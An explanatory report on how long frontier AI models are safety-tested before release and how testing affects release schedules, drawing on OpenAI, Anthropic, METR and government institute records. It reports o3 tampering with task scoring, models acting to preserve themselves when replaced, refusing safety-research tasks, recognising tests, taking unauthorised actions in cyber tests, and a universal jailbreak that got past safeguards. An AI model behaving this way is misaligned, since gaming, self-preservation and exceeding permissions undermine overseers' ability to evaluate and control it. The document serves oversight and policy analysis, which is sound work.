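# Pre-deployment testing and the length of frontier AI release cycles

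## How a frontier model gets from training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a new model, they do pre-deployment testing, which checks for dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network), misbehaviour and weak safeguards. Private evaluators and government institutes often run their own tests in the same period. Much of this testing is voluntary, but the European Union and China have rules in force, and members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would set a legal time limit for review.

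A common objection to compulsory testing is that it would delay releases, and supporters of more testing acknowledge this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for longer outside access but lists delayed releases among its drawbacks. The length of the delay is harder to determine, because some testing runs alongside work the developer would be doing anyway, and a later public release does not necessarily hold up the developer.

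### From pre-training to general release

A model's release cycle runs from its training to its public release. It starts with pre-training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts a neural network's parameters until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of text, code and other data. This takes a great deal of hardware. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it launched in September 2026, came out of its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

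After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers then post-train it. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Other post-training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. One way to release models often is to put the same pre-trained model through several rounds of post-training instead of starting from scratch each time.

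Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. These affect the timetable because testers can start on one before the final version exists. Charnock and colleagues list checkpoints among what a company can give an outside evaluator, along with "helpful-only" versions, which have not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only version lets the evaluator measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

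Staff often use a model before its public release, a practice called internal deployment. One documented case is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI credits the model with finding and implementing key improvements in the software that serves it to users.

The same announcement illustrates the testing stage. OpenAI ran the evaluations required by its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. Internal and external red-teamers tried to make the model do harm or to break its safeguards. OpenAI also added targeted tests of advanced biology and cybersecurity skills and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It treated the model as "High", one level below "Critical", in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

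Release often comes in steps. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Developers who use the model in their own software through the API got it a day later, because OpenAI held that API use needs different safeguards. On 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, a limited set of organisations got access to Astra, which was "not yet generally available". OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. By 9 September, some subscribers could choose Astra in ChatGPT's voice mode, depending on their plan, so the restricted stage probably lasted less than a week for them. Giving a model to selected customers first and everyone else later is called staged release. It gives one model two release dates, and an estimate of delay can differ considerably depending on which date it starts from.

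### Who tests, and for what

The developer does the most testing, since it has the model first and full access to it. Outside testers add independence, and sometimes expertise the developer lacks.

METR, a private non-profit evaluator, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Outside evaluators depend on what the developer chooses to share. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which Charnock and colleagues cite as an example of minimal disclosure.

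The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post it published before the name change, lists what it tested for: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on individuals and society; the ability to act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. The institute's methods differ greatly in speed. Automated question sets scale easily, as do agent tasks, in which a model has to break into a prepared computer system and find a hidden "flag". Expert red-teaming takes more human effort. Human uplift studies, which compare how people do on a task with the AI system and with existing tools such as internet search, are the slowest.

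UK AISI arranged these methods in tiers. Light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turned up something worrying, standard tests with manual work followed for another one to two weeks. A large jump in capability or a worrying finding at that level led to elevated testing, with full expert red-teaming, for several weeks. A model that set off every trigger in turn could therefore spend two to four weeks in testing before the most thorough part began. The institute called the scheme a pilot and its "ideal end state", so these durations are more planned than observed. Still, the logic seems sound, and it means that nobody can fix the length of a good test in advance, because it depends on the early results.

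The American counterpart is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk pointed out. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. For the releases of 2025 and 2026 the relevant name is CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to the Department of Commerce, it is also responsible for coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland-security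 departments and the intelligence agencies.

### Voluntary, contractual and legally required tests

The same test may be voluntary or required. If it is voluntary, the developer decides whether to invite a tester, what to show them, and when testing ends, and can release the model before the tester has finished. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires.

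A voluntary test usually becomes contractual once it starts. The company and the tester sign an engagement letter or a non-disclosure agreement and settle the rules of engagement. The company is then bound, but only to the terms it agreed to.

When the law requires a test, the developer no longer has that choice. A law may require the developer to give a tester access, or it may set a time limit for the review, called a statutory clock, and forbid release until the time runs out or the agency gives its answer. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is between voluntary and legally required testing. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do must, among other duties, give outside evaluators at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) for most model evaluations. Companies have often given much less time.

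Charnock and colleagues argue that the extra time improves testing. With three weeks or less, they write, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, build custom software around the model or re-run tests that failed, so they tend to catch only the obvious problems. Their evidence comes from evaluators' own reports and a review of practice. They did not run an experiment comparing teams given different amounts of time, so how much a fourth week adds is a matter of judgement.

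### Three ways to measure the time

"Testing slows AI down" can mean at least three things, and they can come apart completely.

The *release delay* is how much later the public gets a model than it otherwise would. The *change in the release interval* is how much testing lengthens the time between one developer's successive releases. The *capability delay* is how much later the developer's best internal system arrives than it otherwise would.

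A simple formula gives the release delay:

release delay = max(0, queue + test time − overlap) + remediation

The queue is the number of days a model waits for a free tester. Test time runs from the start of the test to the results. Overlap is the part of testing that runs alongside work the developer would be doing anyway, such as finishing post-training, setting up servers or writing documentation. Remediation is fixing what the tests found. The formula uses max(0, …) because a test that finishes early does not bring the release forward.

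Suppose a test takes 30 days and the testers can start immediately. The developer spends the first 14 days finishing the model, so the test delays the release by only 16 days. The testers find a gap in the safeguards that takes another 5 days to close, which brings the delay to 21 days. If the developer had handed over a checkpoint 30 days before it was ready to launch, only the 5 days of fixes would have delayed the release. If the testers had instead been busy with another company's model for the first 10 days, the delay would have been 31 days.

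The overlap is probably large in practice. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with external experts "for months" on the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.5, which it released only 49 days after GPT-5.4. Some of that work must therefore have begun before GPT-5.4 was released.

But the formula leaves out a drawback of overlap. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day window, so the version the evaluators tested may differ too much from the one the company releases. Starting the test earlier reduces the delay but makes the results less informative about the final product. A developer could narrow the gap by repeating the quick automated tests on the final version, which UK AISI estimates takes a few days, but those days would add to the delay. The formula also assumes that fixing starts when testing ends, so it overstates the delay for a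 developer that fixes problems as the testers report them and understates it for one whose fixes need a fresh test.

None of this necessarily adds to the capability delay. In the 21-day example, staff can use the finished model while the public waits, including for work on its successor, so the capability delay is roughly zero. Testing does add to the delay when it takes resources such as computing power or engineers away from the next model. Charnock and colleagues mention the demand on staff, since a longer evaluation needs employees to oversee it. A rule that barred internal use until the tests were done would also cause a capability delay, as would a pause in training. Such a delay could grow from one model to the next, because developers now use their models to build new ones. Axios reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising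 training.

### When releases become less frequent

Testing can delay each release without making releases less frequent. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 56 days, and a single team tests each one for 30 days, with no overlap between tests and no fixes needed. The team finishes each test 26 days before the next model arrives. Every model comes out 30 days after it is finished, but the public still gets one every 56 days.

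If a developer finishes a model every 56 days and a single team takes 60 days to test each one, a backlog forms. The first model arrives on day 0 and leaves on day 60. The second arrives on day 56, waits 4 days, and leaves on day 120. The third arrives on day 112, waits 8 days, and leaves on day 180. The wait grows by 4 days with each model, reaching 28 days for the eighth, on top of the 60-day test. Releases now come every 60 days instead of every 56. Testing lengthens the interval between releases only when testers need more time per model than the developer needs to produce one. A second team would clear the backlog, since each team would then get a model only every 112 days, but each test would still take 60 days.

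Real models do not arrive at even intervals, so the table uses the dates of OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 onwards. The dates come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) for GPT-5, its *Changelog* for the API releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, its *Model Release Notes* for the models from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 except GPT-5.5, and the announcements already mentioned for GPT-5.5 and Astra. The last two columns show how long each model would have waited for a single team, calculated as if it became ready for testing on its release date.

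| Model | Release date | Days since previous release | Wait if each test takes 30 days | Wait if each test takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 2 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 2 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 0 | 79 |
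| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | 0 | 66 |

From GPT-5.2 on, the gaps between releases range from four to eleven weeks, and the average over the whole series is 56 days. Thirty-day tests would have twice caused a two-day queue. Sixty-day tests would have caused a backlog of more than two months by March 2026, and the long gap before GPT-5.6 would have reduced it only slightly.

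The list depends on which releases and dates are counted. GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model, and API customers got it only on 24 February, 19 days after its launch. Without it, the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is 84 days. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, put GPT-5.5 "just six weeks" after GPT-5.4, but the gap was seven weeks. She also observed that these models increasingly evolve through continuous, incremental updates. A small update may need only a light test, and Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for models with step changes in capability. A rule that set the same testing window for every release would therefore burden small updates the most, although they need the least testing.

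The example's 21-day delay is three quarters of the shortest of these gaps and about a quarter of the eleven-week one. The dates alone are not enough to determine how much testing delayed OpenAI's models, because they already include any time lost to testing. Measuring the delay also requires the date on which the model would have been released without the test, which companies seldom publish.

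## How long OpenAI's models were tested, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI and its outside testers have published how long some of the tests took. Each of these tests could have delayed a release by at most roughly its own length, not counting time spent waiting for it to start or fixing problems it found.

The fullest collection of testing durations is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by Michael Chen, who writes on Substack as miclchen. Chen compiled it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it. Chen asks readers who need verified figures to go to the original documents. The list covers only models with a disclosed duration, so it may not represent usual practice. For o3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5, its figures match what OpenAI or the tester published. For OpenAI's other models, the evidence is the passages Chen quotes from METR's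 reports and from system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

### GPT-4 to o1-preview

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model in March 2023. The idea that GPT-4 had months of testing comes from these dates, but outside testing may have started after recruitment began, and OpenAI did not state how long any one expert had the model.

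OpenAI gave red-teamers a series of GPT-4o snapshots from early March to late June 2024. It launched the model on 13 May, about ten weeks into this testing and about six weeks before it ended. Nobody published how long individual testers had.

The first short testing window on record was in September 2024, for o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. METR had 12 days to test the smaller o1-mini, which it received on 28 August, and six days to test o1-preview, which it received on 3 September. It stopped testing both on 9 September, and OpenAI released them three days later.

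The seven-month figure is the time from the start of a recruitment drive to a launch, while the six-day figure covers only METR's access to o1-preview, which OpenAI's own staff may have tested for much longer. Testing probably did get shorter between 2022 and 2024, but comparing these figures exaggerates the fall by an unknown amount.

### The testing windows of 2025 and 2026

METR's later testing periods are easier to compare because it did broadly the same kind of test each time. In early 2025, METR had access to a GPT-4.5 checkpoint for seven days. For o3 and o4-mini, released that April, OpenAI wrote in the system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR said it took three weeks. METR may have counted analysis and writing as well as access, but neither organisation explained the difference.

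GPT-5 had the longest documented testing window. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and evaluated the model for three weeks before sharing preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, four weeks after METR first got access. In November METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model.

SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that studies biological risks, reported that it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI gives the same dates in its system card for the model.

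| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time | First access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | not stated |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | not stated |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 28 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | not stated |
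| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 days |

Chen's list counts days slightly inconsistently. It gives 3 to 9 September as six days and 2 to 9 April as eight, although the second period is only one day longer. A one-day difference matters much more for a six-day window than for a three-week one.

METR's testing windows lengthened from o1-preview to GPT-5 and then shortened, so they have not declined steadily since 2024. SecureBio's eight days are not part of the same trend, because SecureBio tests knowledge of biology and METR tests long software tasks. The US and UK government institutes also tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI describes their findings in the system card without reporting how long they tested.

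OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July 2026, after a limited preview linked to a US government request. The only duration given for its testing is the "multiple weeks" that OpenAI wrote it spent looking for weaknesses and pressure-testing the system, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. OpenAI also wrote that it was continuing to test during the preview.

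### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, between the releases of GPT-4.5 and o3, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). A summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributed the story to eight people familiar with the matter. They said staff and testing groups had recently had just days to evaluate models, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers reportedly complained that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

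The following week, the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, and a spokesperson directed it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first applied that version to o3 and o4-mini. Under it, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category. OpenAI therefore had a formal review in place when the story appeared, but the complaint was about time and resources, and a formal review can still rest on hurried tests.

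The newspaper's sources are anonymous, but their account fits well with the six days METR had to test o1-preview and the seven it had for GPT-4.5. It fits less well with the 15 days METR had for o3. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but that was after the story was published. No published evidence settles whether the story led to the longer testing period, and METR was also developing a more demanding kind of evaluation at the time.

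### Access time and working time

A testing window is measured in calendar days, but the amount of testing done in it depends on when testers get the right version of the model, how long they wait for information, and how many hours they work. METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much access time and working time can differ.

METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it received a version that exposed the model's reasoning, and it sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained and used the model. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November and told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

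METR's published report includes only results from after the bug notice, except where it refers to an early checkpoint. The preliminary report could therefore have contained only about two days of results on the final model, out of ten days of access. METR may have collected more results afterwards, which would explain why it says the evaluation lasted two weeks.

The first eight days were still useful, because a tester can build tools, find broken tasks and form expectations on a version that is never released. METR read failed runs by the early checkpoint to see whether the model or the task was at fault, and found seven faulty tasks. Six of the ten attempts at METR's two longest projects also came from the early checkpoint.

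During SecureBio's eight days of testing, three experts with PhDs spent about 22 hours in total talking to the two checkpoints, or about one working day per expert. The rest of the testing was automated. It consisted of four sets of biology questions, each run at least ten times, and two groups of tasks in which the model used software tools. Doubling the testing period would not necessarily have doubled the expert hours, because those depend on how many experts SecureBio can call on.

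Company review also takes up part of the release schedule. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned against treating its evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

### What the testers left undone

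METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected higher scores with more elicitation, meaning more work on the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. A short test therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating it.

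A short test can still find a lot. In those 15 days, METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the function that measured the time.

Other gaps had causes besides lack of time. METR said that, for infrastructure reasons, it could not run GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's own scaffold on the same set of tasks as its main test. It read the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts and hoped to cover all its main runs in future. It also accepted OpenAI's answers to its questions without verifying them. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round GPT-5.5's safeguards, because that was not a focus of its assessment. Its experts noticed that harmless-sounding framings could weaken the model's refusals. SecureBio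 concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

The most troubling gap is that UK AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. In six hours of expert work, it had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to retest had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate red-teaming campaigns, which is some reassurance, but those campaigns were a different test. In the formula for release delay, this counts as remediation without a completed retest. The six hours needed to find the problem added almost nothing to the release time,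 and giving UK AISI a working version to retest might not have added much more.

More testing time would not have solved every problem. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. More runs of the same tasks would have had the same ambiguity, so METR would have needed better tasks, which take far longer than one release cycle to build.

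### Why months became days

A test in 2026 should take less time than one in 2022, because software can now do much of the work in parallel and models can sort results for people to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, counted in A100 chips, an older Nvidia processor. About 1,400 such chips running continuously would do that much work in three weeks. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the model's estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

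Automation helps least with tests that depend on people. UK AISI's jailbreak took six hours of expert work, and SecureBio's conversations needed virologists and microbiologists. METR had automated much of its own testing and still thought it had too little time with o3.

A further reason is that many releases are small steps, so testers can reuse earlier work. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes compared with 2 hours 17 minutes. By extrapolating the pace of recent years, METR also estimated a worst-case time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which it judged still too low to bring about the dangers it was studying. An assessment that covers six months of expected progress can serve for several releases if each new model stays on the trend, though METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough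 or an unusually large training run could break that trend. OpenAI also reuses tests within a single release. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with more computation per answer, so OpenAI mostly relies on one set of safety tests for both and tests Pro separately only where the extra computation might change the risks.

Some of the shortest testing windows were for models that made large advances, so the size of an advance did not determine how long a model was tested. METR had six days with o1-preview, which introduced a new kind of model, and 15 days with o3, whose results exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends.

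The remaining explanation is competitive pressure, which the Financial Times' sources pointed to and which best fits the short windows for important models. It is also the hardest to measure from outside, since short tests can result from either haste or efficiency. The main evidence against a purely competitive explanation is GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR its longest window for a flagship release in a crowded market, three months after METR's short o3 evaluation. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, credited "increased access (plus improved evals science)" for a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, as Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported. Besides having extra days, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a new checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead, according to METR's *Progress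 Report June-August 2025* (2025). Competition probably pushed OpenAI towards short tests, but the company could still choose longer ones.

Shorter testing windows did not necessarily save an equal amount of release time, because much of the testing overlapped with OpenAI's own work. OpenAI did not tell METR which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint was final until seven days after METR first had access. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5, both slightly different from the one OpenAI released, and finished 14 days before the launch. Neither test is likely to have delayed a release by its full length, and SecureBio's may not have delayed GPT-5.5 at all.

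A hurried developer has most reason to cut the time between the final version and the launch, which is also when a tester's results are most informative. For GPT-5, the four weeks from METR's first access to the release contained 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice sets for most evaluations. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had five business days between receiving the checkpoint that became final and sending its preliminary report, and the bug notice came on the third day. If a rule counted from first access, a developer could satisfy it almost entirely with early checkpoints and little delay. If it counted from the final version, much less of the testing would overlap with development, and the release could be delayed by most of the 20 days.

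## Government testing windows for Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic has published how long UK AISI and CAISI tested some of its Claude models. OpenAI did not publish this for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's published times cover three models released between September 2025 and February 2026, two from its Opus class and one from the less capable Sonnet class. The table draws on Anthropic's system cards, Chen's list and, for one release date, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

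| Model | Release date | Tester | Testing time | Start of testing to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | 7 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | one week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | not stated |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | not stated |
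| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | one week | not stated |

These windows are short even by UK AISI's standards, since all three of its Claude tests would fit inside the lightest tier of its pilot scheme. The eight days with Opus 4.5 included about six business days, compared with the 20 in the EU's code of practice.

Chen's list runs to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but has no Claude model after Opus 4.6. UK AISI still had early access to Claude after that. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Early access can mean three days or three weeks, so his statement doesn't add any testing windows to the table.

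### What fits into a week

UK AISI spent part of its week with Sonnet 4.5 testing how the model behaves when it learns that another model will replace it. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the institute reported, as an early finding, that Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The institute built the tests on a tool that Anthropic shared with it before publication. This saved time but made an outside test depend partly on the developer's software.

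A second finding was that Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted 16.6% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. This behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness, made the first finding harder to trust because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use.

The institute focused its testing of Opus 4.5 on whether the model would sabotage safety research. It simulated a frontier AI company where the model worked as a research assistant and had opportunities to do so, and it found no sabotage. By then the institute had also built its own scaffold, and on harmless tasks models struggled to distinguish the coding sessions it produced from real use.

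UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, too little time to develop the tests it ran, so it relied on that preparation. It again found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. It refused 26% of safety research tasks, down from 60%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which describes the institute's method in full, came out on 1 April, almost two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

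The institute acknowledged that it had tested a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other route to harm. It also warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

Testers need more runs to detect rarer behaviour. If something never happens in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that it happens in fewer than about 3/*n* of them. In late July 2026, according to eWeek, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in four days. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Even if there had been none, the institute could have been 95% confident only that such actions occur in fewer than about 2.5% of runs. A few days are enough to catch a fault that appears in one run out of ten, but catching one that appears in one run out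 of ten thousand takes far more computing. No number of runs will expose a model that misbehaves only in situations the testers never create.

CAISI used its week with Opus 4.5 to test whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols and creative ideas for biological threats. In Anthropic's own test, PhD-level experts had four days to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Those who could use Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal, although it considered that threshold highly conservative. A result this close to the threshold deserves a repeat. Anthropic promised further work on it but released the model without waiting for that work.

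### Apollo Research and Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an independent non-profit, tests whether models secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It had also tested Sonnet 4.5 and found strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models. But Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

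Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary co-written with Anthropic, it added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 twelve days after Apollo first had access, and Chen notes that Apollo's actual testing time was shorter.

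Lack of time explains only part of this decision. Apollo had no ready method for testing a model that kept recognising its tests, and a second week might not have produced one. UK AISI was able to report results on the same model because it could reuse a realistic test environment from the previous release, though it warned that evaluation awareness complicated those results. The work testers do between releases may matter more than a few extra days before a release.

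*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers "only days". The reviewer expected that they would have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly. The complaint is about the strength of the evidence, so it would hold even if Opus 4.6 turned out to be safe.

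### How many models the institutes can test

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to evaluation partnerships with the US institute in 2024. On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. The two older agreements continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five agreements are voluntary, but the administration was already considering a compulsory review and issued an executive order on the subject in June.

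CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. UK AISI assessed 30 models in the two years from 2023 to 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). That averages one model every 24 days. The two totals are not directly comparable, because an "assessment" can be anything from an automated run to weeks of expert work.

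CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press report that América TeVé published in Spanish. That would put UK AISI's budget at about $80 million. Despite its larger budget, UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, while CAISI had a week. A larger budget pays for better preparation and more parallel work, but in a voluntary system the developer decides when access begins.

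CAISI has also lost its leaders. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and dismissed him after four days. The Washington Post reported that his ties to Anthropic had worried White House officials. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. Without them, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to write about its tests, and Anthropic's account of CAISI's week testing Opus 4.5 is two sentences long.

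Testing capacity matters most when several developers release models close together. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June 2026 and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, while OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Suppose a single team had to test all three models one at a time, and each was ready on the date given. If each test took one week, every test could start as soon as the model was ready. If each took four weeks, the team would finish Sonnet 5 on 28 July, GPT-5.6 on 25 August and Opus 5 on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5 was ready. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, that same day. Both institutes can presumably run more than one test at a time, but CAISI would find it harder to staff a second or third team on its budget.

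### The White House's request to test first

In September 2026 the order in which governments tested new models became a diplomatic problem. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

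The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Bloomberg described it as a change of policy. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. This is consistent with the official's account only if US testers saw Astra first. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the US government to give partners at home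 and abroad access as soon as possible.

The restriction may not have lasted long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access.

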